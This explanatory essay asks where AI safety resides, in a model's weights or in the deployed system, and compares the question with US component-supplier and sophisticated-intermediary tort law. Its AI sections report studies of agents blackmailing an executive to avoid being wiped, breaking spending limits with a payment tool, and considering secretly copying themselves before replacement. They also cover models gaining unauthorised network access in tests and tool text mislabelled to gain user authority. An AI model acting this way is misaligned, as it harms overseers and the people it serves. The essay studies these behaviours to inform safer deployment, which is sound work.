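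Still, the method suggests that a model developer could usefully state which safeguards were in place during testing. A developer selling a model for payments might state that it tested the model only in systems where code enforces the spending limit and a person approves each new payee. The bookkeeping company would then have to provide both safeguards or test its own arrangement.

Some trained protections already depend on assumptions like these. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to resolve conflicts between instructions according to their source. The deployer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool, such as an invoice from a file reader, ranks last. But the model identifies the source from labels that the scaffold attaches to each piece of text. If the bookkeeping company's scaffold pasted the invoice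 into the user's message, the label would give a stranger's text the user's authority, and the protection could fail even though it is in the weights.

Deployers can check such assumptions only if they know about them, and developers of open-weight models often disclose little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. All but two had a model card, a document that describes the model, and 376 had material about safety. But this material was often a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe the tests or the conditions in which safety gets worse. More popular models didn't have more thorough documentation. However, the study measured thoroughness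 by counting keywords, which is a crude method because a card can mention bias many times without telling a deployer anything useful.

### Capability, disposition and hazard

Part of the disagreement about whether safety is "in" a model comes from using one word for several things. A capability is something the model can do. A disposition is what it tends to do across settings. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls this a propensity and gives the example of a model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but refrains. A hazard, as in engineering, is something that can go wrong in a particular use.

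Capabilities are mostly in the weights, but the system affects how much of them a user gets. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a 2025 American mathematics competition at different levels of reasoning effort, which can be set with a few words in the system prompt. Without tools, the model got 50.4% of the answers right at low effort and 92.5% at high effort. With tools, it got 72.9% at low effort. The weights were the same in all three tests, and a developer that tested only low effort without tools would have badly underestimated what its customers could do with the model.

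For dangerous capabilities, a developer also has to allow for users who retrain the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training private versions to be more dangerous in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Its safety advisers concluded that the retrained model still did not reach the level the company classes as "High". OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data. If a model lacks an ability even after determined retraining, every product that uses the weights starts without it, although a deployer could still add it through a database or another tool.

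*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which trains a model to behave as people want, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when somebody is trying to get round them. What people want often depends on context and preference. Developers can build in hard limits through the training data or the weights, and deployers can add them around the finished system. The paper recommends combining all of these methods because each can fail in its own way when used alone.

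It is harder to say whether dispositions belong to the weights or to the system. The weights determine how a model responds to a given input, but attributing a disposition to the model is a claim about many inputs, including ones nobody has tried. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, Llama never broke the transfer limit in conversation but often broke it when it had a payment tool. Those results fit the description "respects spending limits in conversation", but the broader "respects spending limits" would be false of those weights.

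A hazard is never in the weights alone. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

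Closing the connection would have prevented these three incidents without fixing the models' faults. That matters because a model can also misbehave when its internet access is intentional. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, although the model was again running without its safeguards.

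### How far trained dispositions carry over

A deployer could rely on a trained disposition much more if it held in every setting. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has called this problem of generalisation the "fundamental challenge" of alignment. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that models increasingly work in environments unlike those in their training, where people can't be sure how they will act.

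*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence about this from Anthropic's own models. The paper uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the agent learns from a company's emails that an executive is going to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 did the harmful thing 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

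The researchers mostly blame gaps in the training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of their safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. This had been enough for models that people used mainly as chatbots, but not for agents.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Training worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data when the examples instead showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving thoughtful advice, without using tools or acting itself.

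The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the test dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A law that required developers to pass a fixed test could therefore backfire, because some would train on something close to the test, and deployers could then learn little about their own products from a good score.

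Other training changes carried over too. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were no use in those conversations.

The same researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of a character called Claude. If the bookkeeping company called its assistant Penny, it might therefore lose some of the benefit of the safety training, even though the weights would be unchanged. This was one test on an older model, which also behaved badly under its own name, so the effect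 in current models could be much smaller.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that the effects of training could carry over to new settings. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these faults on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in longer simulated conversations. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, but that result comes from applying them again to another model, so a deployer can't infer from it whether a disposition will survive in a new product.

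*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues that one method carried over well and another did not.

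Those experiments were also mostly on small and medium-sized models, and blackmail is very different from a split payment. But they show that a developer can improve its model's behaviour in settings unlike those it trained on, so it is reasonable to expect developers to try. Nobody can yet guarantee that the improvement will carry over to a particular product.

### Asking a model how it would behave

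Many safety tests give the model a few lines describing a situation and a question about what it would do. In one, the model is told that it is a babysitter and can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions poorly predict how an agent using the same model will act.

These tests assume that what a model writes in reply to a short description matches what it will do in a scaffold, with real inputs and tools. They also assume that its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality questionnaires, which are valid only if people who score as extraverted also behave that way.

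Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it would. An agent inside that company would instead receive a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about the new model and a list of files, with nothing marked as an ethical choice. The agent would have to work out for itself that it was about to be replaced, and it could do many things besides answer yes or no.

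They describe their case as preliminary and the question as open. Llama's payments in the simulated bank support their case. Gringras's scaffold tests can't settle the matter because they also consisted of questions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same weakness in current alignment training. The experiment with ethical advice partly addresses their concern, because training a model only to give advice improved its behavior as an agent. But Kutasov and colleagues could know this only because they also tested the agent's actions.

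### What stays behind when the weights leave

OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many organisations will build the models into different systems. It says some of these organisations will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections in OpenAI's hosted products, since the filters and monitors around a hosted model don't come with the download.

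Narayanan and Kapoor think the ability to monitor use is a notable advantage of hosted models. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account and treat a later attack as evidence of the owner's intent, whereas a model must accept or refuse each request as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would presumably include a bookkeeping company that ran downloaded weights on its own servers. But they noted in 2024 that developers had published too little for outsiders to judge how well such monitoring worked.

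A company that downloads and runs the weights itself can also try to monitor the model by inspecting its internal activity, while a customer that only sends text to the developer's server has to rely on the developer to do this. Inspection is an alternative to reading the model's answers and written reasoning, which Lindsey is concerned will catch fewer problems because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. But it takes expertise that a small bookkeeping company probably doesn't have.

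Trained refusals travel with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them, and a deployer might weaken them by accident. Good dispositions can survive some further training. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefit of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so the result is weak evidence of how training on several thousand old invoices would affect a model. If the bookkeeping company trains its copy on such invoices, it should test the new version for safety even if the developer tested the original thoroughly.

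Developers can forbid harmful uses through an acceptable use policy, but only 106 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had one. Deployers may also be unable to tell where a model's refusal behaviour came from, because many developers train new models partly on the output of older ones and rarely disclose this in a standard form.

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that other organisations will "make and implement their own decisions" about how to keep their systems safe. This fairly describes who controls what after release, but it comes from the supplier, and a court could still ask whether the model was sound when OpenAI released it.

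## When does tort law excuse the supplier of a component?

When a finished product injures someone, American courts usually don't hold the supplier of a part, such as a motor, valve or plastic, liable if the part was sound and the supplier had no real hand in designing the product. This is the component-supplier defence, which judges more often call the component parts doctrine. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp*, Drowota (2001) wrote for Tennessee's highest court and found that every court to face the question had adopted the doctrine.

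The usual statement of the rule is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in the late 1990s. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts can adopt its wording, as those of Tennessee and Rhode Island have done with this section. It covers raw materials as well as manufactured parts. Under section 5, a supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

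- The part is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise the claim against the supplier fails, although the injured person can still sue the company that built the product.

### A defective part

Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, gives the example of a truck tyre that bursts because of a flaw. The tyre maker is liable even though another company built the truck, but only if the flaw caused the accident. If the truck crashed because its brakes failed, the flaw in the tyre would be irrelevant. The maker of a sound bolt is not liable for a badly designed car that contains it.

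Defects are harder to identify in a part that the factory made exactly as planned. Such a part may still have an unsafe design or lack a necessary warning. In one case Fischer discusses, a man was hurt when he dived into an above-ground swimming pool without knowing its depth. The court held the maker of the pool's replacement liner liable because the liner had no depth markers. A pool liner has only one use, so its maker could work out what every customer's pool would need.

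The Restatement's commentary contrasts the liner with plastic foam that a company sells in bulk for many uses, including disposable dishes. Even if the foam supplier knows about the dangers of foam dishes, it has no duty to warn about them when the dish manufacturer also knows.

A part with many uses can still be defective if it poses the same danger in most of them. In *Beauchamp v. Russell*, a worker tried to clear a jammed box-stacking machine after someone had cut the power. Air pressure remained in the lines, and the machine's plates closed on him. The air valve's manufacturer had not designed the machine, but there was evidence that it could have written a single set of warnings and installation instructions to suit all its customers. The court therefore let a jury decide whether it should have.

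### Substantial participation

Suppliers often help their customers, and courts have to decide how much help makes a supplier responsible for the result. Under the commentary on section 5, which Tennessee's court adopted along with the rule, a supplier participates substantially if the manufacturer invites it to design a part specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the part will fit. Playing a large role in choosing the most suitable part also counts. Making a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and giving technical services or advice about the part is not enough by itself.

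The line between designing a part for a product and designing one to the buyer's specifications is thin, and seems to depend on which company worked out what the product needed. Rhode Island's highest court considered this issue in *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co., Inc* (Goldberg, 1999), after a worker's arm was crushed where a conveyor's belt met a pulley. Colmar, a distributor, had received the conveyor's length, width, speed and type of motor. It worked out which parts the system needed, bought them and supplied them to a contractor, who built the conveyor without a guard at that point. The pulley's manufacturer had no role in the design, so the court excused it. But Colmar had chosen the parts for this particular conveyor, and the court held that a jury could find it liable.

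Fischer doubts that participation was the right test for Colmar. Colmar said that a contractor has to make such guards on site, to fit each conveyor. If that was true, Colmar could not have supplied the guard, however much it had helped with the design. Fischer prefers three factors from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.*: the stage at which the trade usually fits the safety device, which company knows most about the danger, and when it is most practical to fit the device. In *Verge*, Ford had sold a truck chassis that another company turned into a garbage truck, which later reversed into a man. The court did not hold Ford liable for the lack of a reversing alarm, because Ford's chassis went into many kinds of truck, not all of which needed an alarm, and the other company knew more about garbage trucks.

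Even a supplier that participated substantially is liable only if the integration made the product defective and that defect caused the harm. The accident behind Drowota's opinion illustrates both requirements. A microwave oven factory had a line of six metal presses from Komatsu. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. But the layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch that beam off to run the line. A worker, McArthur Davis, was reaching into that press for scrap metal when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

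Davis's own expert criticised the press line, not the individual press. On Davis's account, the integration created the defect by disabling a working guard, and the defect caused his injury because the guard's beam would have detected his hand. The remaining question was whether Komatsu had participated in the integration. Another company, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory's specifications, while a Komatsu technician had installed the presses. Installation alone looks like the kind of technical service that doesn't count as participation. The Tennessee court did not decide the question, because a federal court had asked it only what the state's law was.

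### Why the law excuses suppliers

The Restatement's commentary calls it "unjust and inefficient" to make a supplier pay merely because a manufacturer used a sound part in an unsafe way. To protect itself, the supplier would have to examine products it had no role in developing and employ people who understood them well enough to correct the manufacturer's engineers. Both companies would then be doing the same design work. The burden would be heaviest for suppliers of multi-purpose parts, who would need experts in every industry they sold to.

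Fischer gives the example of Teflon, a plastic coating developed for industrial and household use. Its manufacturer sold very small quantities to companies that made medical implants. Research into its safety inside the body would probably have cost far more than those sales brought in, so a manufacturer required to do it would have had a strong incentive to stop selling Teflon for medical purposes. Patients would then have lost the good implants along with the bad. An implant company can judge whether its product is worth the research and include the cost in the price.

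Another argument is based on fairness. A company that helped design a dangerous car bears some moral responsibility for it, but the company that made one of its bolts bears hardly any.

*The Buck Stops Here*, a *Florida Bar Journal* article that supports section 5, considers two objections to it: an injured person may get nothing if the company that built the product is bankrupt and the supplier has a defence, and suppliers may choose not to learn what their customers do with their parts. The article answers that bankruptcy is a risk in most product cases, and that a supplier can still be liable if it knows much more about the danger than the manufacturer does. Courts have also held suppliers liable for following a customer's design that they actually knew to be excessively dangerous. But this liability falls on suppliers that already know about the danger, so it gives the others little reason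 to find out.

### When someone else adds the dangerous part

Sometimes the harm comes from something that another company attached to the supplier's product years later. The California Supreme Court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012) concerned Patrick O'Neil, who served on the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967 and supervised repairs in its engine and boiler rooms. The repairs released asbestos dust from the insulation around the ship's pumps and valves and from the seals inside them. Nearly 40 years later he developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and died at 62.

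His family sued Crane, which had made the valves, and Warren, which had made the pumps. Both companies had supplied their equipment with asbestos seals at least 20 years before O'Neil came aboard. By then, the Navy had long since replaced the original seals with other companies' products, and other companies had also made the insulation. The family argued that Crane and Warren should have foreseen the use of these other products and warned about them.

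The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable for harm from another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. Foreseeing the danger was not enough. The court applied this limit to negligence as well as strict liability. Crane and Warren had earned nothing from the replacement parts and had no control over what the Navy bought. If manufacturers had to warn about every product a customer might use with theirs, they would have to become experts in other companies' goods, and users might ignore all the warnings because there were so many.

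It mattered that the pumps and valves could work without asbestos. The Navy's specifications required asbestos, but there was no evidence that the equipment needed it to function. The judges expressed no opinion on a product that could operate only with a defective part.

The example of harmful participation comes from an earlier case, *DeLeon*, about a bin that a company had designed for a specific place in a factory. The company's designer visited the site but did not notice an exposed rotating shaft overhead, and a worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in the shaft. Neither the bin nor the shaft had to be defective on its own, because the danger came from putting them close together. The bin's maker had helped decide where the bin would go, so it could be liable even though the factory owner had built the shaft.

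### When the product's normal use creates the danger

A product can also cause harm even when the harmful substance comes from something else. In *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld/Scott Fetzger Co*, Armstrong (2004), writing for a California appeals court, considered the claim of a lamp maker who had cut, sanded and ground metal with power tools. He blamed his lung disease on dust from the metal and from the abrasive discs attached to the tools. The toolmakers replied that none of the dust came from their products. But the lamp maker alleged in his complaint that the tools had no use without the discs, and that the discs were harmless until a tool drove them.

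If that was right, the usual reasons for excusing a supplier did not apply. The toolmakers only had to know what happened when someone used a grinder on metal, which did not require experts in many industries. The tools also went straight to their users, so there was no later manufacturer who could have designed a safer product.

Armstrong contrasted this with a case in which a court excused the maker of the motor in a meat grinder that had injured someone. The injured person argued that the harm would have been less severe if the motor had stopped as soon as it was switched off. But the motor was a standard one that could have gone into many machines, and its maker had not designed the grinder. A feature that makes one machine safer may be useless or unsuitable in another.

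The court did not find that the toolmakers had done anything wrong. They had asked it to dismiss the case before anyone presented evidence, so it had to assume that the complaint was true. The companies said that their tools also worked on wood, plastic and glass and took many kinds of attachment, which they could have tried to prove at a trial.

In *O'Neil*, the California Supreme Court accepted the result but read it narrowly. The power tools inevitably produced harmful dust in normal use, and their own motion released it, whereas nothing about the pumps and valves released asbestos. The court warned that under any broader exception, match makers might have to warn people about dynamite.

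Some difficult cases fall in between. *Sherman v. Hennessy Industries, Inc.* (Manella, 2015) concerned a machine for shaping brake linings, which allegedly released asbestos dust from other companies' linings. According to Goldberg Segalla's *California Appellate Court Reverses Dismissal of Two Cases Where Equipment Was Used*, the appeals court revived the claims. It said that the exception requires a "special relationship" between the product and the harm, and noted that *O'Neil* had not defined one.

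### When a material injures the person using it

Suppliers of raw materials have tried to use the defence against workers who handle those materials. Flavio Ramos made metal parts for more than 30 years, mostly at one foundry that poured molten metal into moulds made of materials such as plaster, sand and limestone. He developed the same disease as the lamp maker and blamed the fumes and dust. In the California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), the suppliers relied on an earlier decision that treated metal products as components because an employer used them to manufacture something else.

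The California Supreme Court rejected that approach. The defence applies when a manufacturer has turned a sound material into a different product and a defect in that product injures someone. If a casting that the foundry had designed badly had broken and injured a customer, a supplier of sound metal might have had this defence. But Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had made him ill when he used them as the suppliers intended. The suppliers didn't have to investigate an unfamiliar product to find this danger. According to the complaint, they knew how the foundry would use their materials, and several had designed the materials to meet its needs.

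The suppliers could still win without the defence. Ramos had to prove that either a defect in the materials' design or inadequate warnings from the suppliers had caused his illness. The judges also left open whether the suppliers could have relied on the foundry to warn its own workers.

### When a safe product needs a dangerous part

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the question that *O'Neil* left open, about products that need a dangerous part. Two Navy veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, had developed cancer after working on ships with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. Five companies had made the equipment. They delivered much of it as "bare metal", without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos on board. The families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn. The asbestos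 manufacturers had gone bankrupt, and the families apparently believed that the Navy was immune from suit.

Lower courts had taken three approaches to such cases. Some held a manufacturer liable if it could foresee that buyers would use its product with the dangerous part. Others excused any manufacturer that had not made, sold or fitted that part, even if its own product required one. Six of the nine justices chose a middle course, under which a manufacturer has a duty to warn if:

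- its product requires the addition of a part;
- it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if the product would be useless without it, if the manufacturer tells buyers to add it, or if the manufacturer builds it in knowing that buyers will have to replace it with a similar one.

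The majority reasoned that an equipment maker often knows more about the combined product than the supplier of the added part. A turbine maker knows what its turbine needs, but an asbestos manufacturer may not know where its material will end up. Manufacturers already have to warn about their own products, so one more warning would usually be a small burden.

Three justices dissented and would have required each company to warn only about its own product. They wrote that a cook who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives but not about undercooked meat. They also thought the test would be hard to apply. They asked whether a turbine "requires" asbestos if a substitute exists but costs more or works less well, and whether the whole ship might count as the combined product. In that case, even the propeller's manufacturer would have to warn about insulation on the turbines.

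The decision is narrow. It concerns only a duty to warn, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without finding the companies liable. It also applies only to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors, so state courts can still follow *O'Neil* in other cases. The two decisions could lead to different results on similar facts. Crane and Warren had originally supplied some equipment with asbestos seals, and if they knew that the Navy would have to replace those seals with new asbestos ones, the maritime test might have required a warning.

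### Three questions for any supplier

The first question about any supplier is whether its part was sound in design, manufacture and warnings. Much of the argument in practice is about whether a missing guard or warning was a fault in the part, as with the pool liner, or only in the finished product, as with the foam dishes.

Whether the part was multi-purpose also matters, though Section 5 does not expressly make this a condition. In California, the appeals court in *O'Neil* limited the defence to multi-use or interchangeable parts, although another appeals court had rejected that limit, and the California Supreme Court declined to settle the matter. But the fewer uses a part has, the easier it is for the supplier to foresee how it could hurt someone, and the weaker the case for excusing the supplier.

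Liability also depends on who designed the combination. A supplier does not become responsible for a customer's decisions by making a part solely for that customer. *The Buck Stops Here* describes a metalworking company that built a tank to a customer's specifications, with holes cut for safety devices. The customer put the tank into a larger system without installing the devices. A New Jersey court held that the company did not have to install them or warn the system's users that they were missing.

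## When may a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others?

The component-supplier defence protects only suppliers of non-defective parts. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a dangerous product supplied without an adequate warning counts as defective, even if it is a raw material that nobody designed. The supplier of such a material may have another defence, the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, if it reasonably relied on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others.

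Suppliers want this defence because they often can't reach the people at risk. Sand and chemicals may arrive at a factory loose, in a railway car or tank truck. A warning on the truck will not reach somebody who later saws through the finished product, and the supplier probably doesn't know who that person is. The manufacturer is better placed to warn that person because it can print a warning on the product or its packaging. If it doesn't, a court may have to decide whether the supplier should have done more.

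A supplier may not need to rely on a knowledgeable buyer if its material is safe in itself. A California appeals court held that a company that sold silicone in bulk, knowing it would be used in breast implants, had no duty to warn the women who received them. The court's reasons were much the same as those for excusing other component suppliers. Asbestos and silica dust are different because they can kill people who inhale them.

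### The rule in the Restatements

The doctrine grew out of section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. Under this section, the supplier of a dangerous product is liable for injuries if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger and doesn't take reasonable care to inform them. Comment n, part of the official commentary, covers suppliers that give the information to someone else to pass on. It says that informing the buyer is not always enough, because there must be "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach the people who need it. But it also says that modern life would be intolerable if nobody could rely on others to do their duty.

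The drafters declined to lay down a fixed rule. In *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros* (District Court, W.D. Virginia, 1984), a federal judge drew six factors from their discussion:

- the dangerous condition of the product;
- the purpose for which people use it;
- the form of any warnings the supplier gave;
- how reliably the buyer will pass information on;
- the size of the risk, which depends on how likely the harm is and how serious it would be;
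- the burden on the supplier of warning every user directly.

A supplier may trust an ordinary buyer to warn others if the worst likely harm is trivial and the supplier knows nothing bad about the buyer. It may have to do more if it knows that the buyer is careless or would lose sales by telling the truth. If the product is very dangerous, relying on even a careful buyer may be unreasonable, and the supplier may have to put its own warning label on the product if that is feasible.

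The Restatement (Third) addresses the same question more briefly in section 2, comment i, which lists three factors: how serious the risks are, how likely the buyer is to pass the information on, and whether warning users directly would be feasible and effective. According to the Texas Supreme Court's *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004), the notes to the Restatement (Third) indicate that its drafters intended no change in substance.

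In *Persons v. Salomon North America*, a California appeals court held that a manufacturer of ski bindings could reasonably rely on a rental shop instead of warning each skier itself. A skier had fallen and the bindings had not released properly. The manufacturer knew that they were incompatible with certain untreated plastic boots, and had told the shop how to recognise and treat these boots. The court reasoned that the manufacturer had no effective way to warn each skier, and that the shop had its own legal duties to its customers.

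### Asbestos in the pipes

William Webb handled cement pipe between 1969 and 1979 as a warehouseman and truck driver. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 doctors found that he had mesothelioma, the same cancer Patrick O'Neil had.

Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest manufacturer of asbestos products, made the pipe. In the 1970s a broker, Special Electric, arranged for a South African mining company to ship Johns-Manville crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. The pipe's formula did not include crocidolite, but the pipe contained traces of it because Johns-Manville recycled scraps of its other products into the mixture.

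A jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge then set aside the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn such an expert buyer. The California Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have let the verdict stand. It formally adopted the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine and held that a supplier must prove two things to use it:

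- The supplier gave the buyer an adequate warning, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- The supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later come into contact with the product.

Special Electric had not asked the jury to consider this defence, and the evidence did not clearly establish either part of it. Johns-Manville required warning labels on the bags, but a supervisor at its plant recalled that bags of crocidolite had none until the early 1980s. Special Electric replied that Johns-Manville didn't need a warning because it had known since the 1930s that asbestos was a health hazard, and had its own research department and a large asbestos mine in Quebec. But the mine produced a less dangerous kind of asbestos, and there was no evidence that Johns-Manville knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least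 one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer.

Special Electric had also never tried to show that it was counting on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Jurors may infer reliance from how two companies dealt with each other, but there was no evidence to support that inference here. A supplier therefore can't succeed merely by pointing out, decades later, that its buyer could have warned others. The jury could also have found any reliance unreasonable, since a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

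The court expected suppliers to take more care as the danger increased. The supplier of an extremely dangerous material may need to ask what warnings its buyer gives. Suppliers can generally presume that a manufacturer will meet its legal duty to warn customers, but they cannot ignore facts that suggest otherwise. A manufacturer may have a financial reason not to warn them, because a warning could make its product harder to sell.

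Two of the seven justices agreed that Special Electric should lose but thought the new test too lenient. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that a supplier can put a warning in a sales contract or on the packaging for almost nothing. She would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. Otherwise, each company in a chain could assume that the next one knew, and no one would give a warning. The majority replied that a seller need not tell an expert buyer what it already knows. That is reasonable when the buyer does know, but it doesn't address her concern about buyers that are unaware of a danger they should know about.

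### Two foundries

Two cases about foundry sand show what a buyer has to know. Casting metal in sand moulds breaks some of the sand into silica particles too small to see. Workers who inhale enough of them over several years can develop silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs.

In *Goodbar*, about 132 current and former workers at a Virginia foundry sued twelve suppliers of sand and related products. The sand arrived loose in railway cars and went by conveyor into silos, so the workers never saw any packaging. The suppliers accepted, for the sake of argument, that the workers had not known about the danger.

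The federal District Court for the Western District of Virginia ruled for the suppliers without a trial on the duty to warn, mainly because the foundry knew so much about the hazards of dust. Its vice president had attended a 1935 industry meeting that discussed health hazards and dust collection. An insurer had studied dust at the foundry in 1955. The foundry x-rayed workers' chests, provided respirators, and spent about $1 million on dust control between 1974 and 1983. Its sand specialist said he would have considered warnings from the suppliers unnecessary.

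The judge also thought direct warnings would be impractical. Workers came and went constantly, only the foundry could train them continuously, and instructions from twelve suppliers might have confused them. A sand supplier also could not realistically have made such a large customer let it in to teach the workers.

The foundry knew the dangers of silica dust, but its safety record was poor. Federal inspectors had found too much silica dust there in 1973, and a doctor had earlier identified about 40 workers whose x-rays suggested silicosis. The workers' experts argued that a company that had done so little about the problem could not be called sophisticated. The judge disagreed because the foundry clearly had the information and the suppliers could assume it would use it. This reasoning addresses what the foundry knew, but is less convincing on whether the suppliers could rely on it to warn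 its workers. An appeals court nevertheless upheld the decision, as the same trial court noted in *Fisher v. Monsanto Co* (1994).

The supplier fared worse in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Gray v. Badger Mining Corp* (2004). Lawrence Gray had worked at another foundry for most of the years from 1951 to 1998 and also developed silicosis. His employer knew that silica was dangerous. It had installed a dust collection system, monitored the air and x-rayed its workers every year. It also gave Gray disposable masks, which he believed protected him.

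Badger Mining, which supplied sand to the foundry, had reason to know that they did not. In the 1980s its safety director had found that disposable masks didn't seal properly over long periods, and the company had decided that its own employees would not use them. But the safety sheet it sent told customers only to use respirators approved by either of two government agencies, and those included disposable masks.

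The Minnesota Supreme Court held that Badger Mining was not entitled to win without a trial, because it was unclear whether the foundry knew enough and whether the safety sheet was adequate. As the court described the doctrine, the buyer must already know as much about the dangers as the supplier or learn it from the supplier's warnings and instructions. A foundry can know about silicosis without knowing that its masks don't protect workers from it. The two sides had agreed in advance what Badger Mining would pay under either outcome of the appeal, so no jury had to decide these questions.

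### When employers know and workers do not

Sometimes an entire industry knows about a danger and does little to protect its workers. Humble Sand & Gravel, a family business with eight employees, sold flint to companies that blasted it at steel pipes to clean them. Raymond Gomez started work at one of these companies at 18. He read on Humble's bags that the flint could injure his health without proper protective equipment. The label left out that the dust could kill him and that only a hood with its own air supply would protect him. When he asked about the label, his foreman told him he would be all right with his hood and mask.

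Gomez wore the hood while blasting but took it off for other work around the dust, and he developed silicosis. A jury awarded him about $2 million. The Texas Supreme Court held that Humble did not need to tell blasting companies about a danger that their industry had recognised for decades. But most of their workers did not know about it, and many employers were careless. A 1974 survey of some 400 businesses had found their respiratory equipment "generally deplorable". Employers had a legal duty to protect their workers, but so many ignored it that suppliers could not rely on it alone.

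The court did not rule for Gomez either. It considered the whole industry because a small supplier could hardly investigate every customer. There was no evidence that workers elsewhere saw the labels on bags or would have been safer if the labels had said more. The judges also worried that making suppliers responsible might make employers even less careful. They ordered a new trial, in which Humble would have to show that better labels would generally not have worked. The California test instead depends largely on what a particular supplier knew about a particular buyer.

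### Doctors and trained users

Under a related rule about "learned intermediaries", the manufacturer of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who can then advise the patient. Rybicki and Sacks (2025) trace the term to a 1966 federal appeals decision and write that nearly every state recognises the rule.

A drug company may rely on doctors to warn patients even though it could print a leaflet for them. The Texas Supreme Court explained that patients are better off hearing the warning from their own doctor. A doctor can relate the risk to a patient's illness and other medicines, whereas Johns-Manville knew nothing about the people who would handle its pipe. The supplier of an industrial material generally has to show that it took reasonable care in relying on the buyer.

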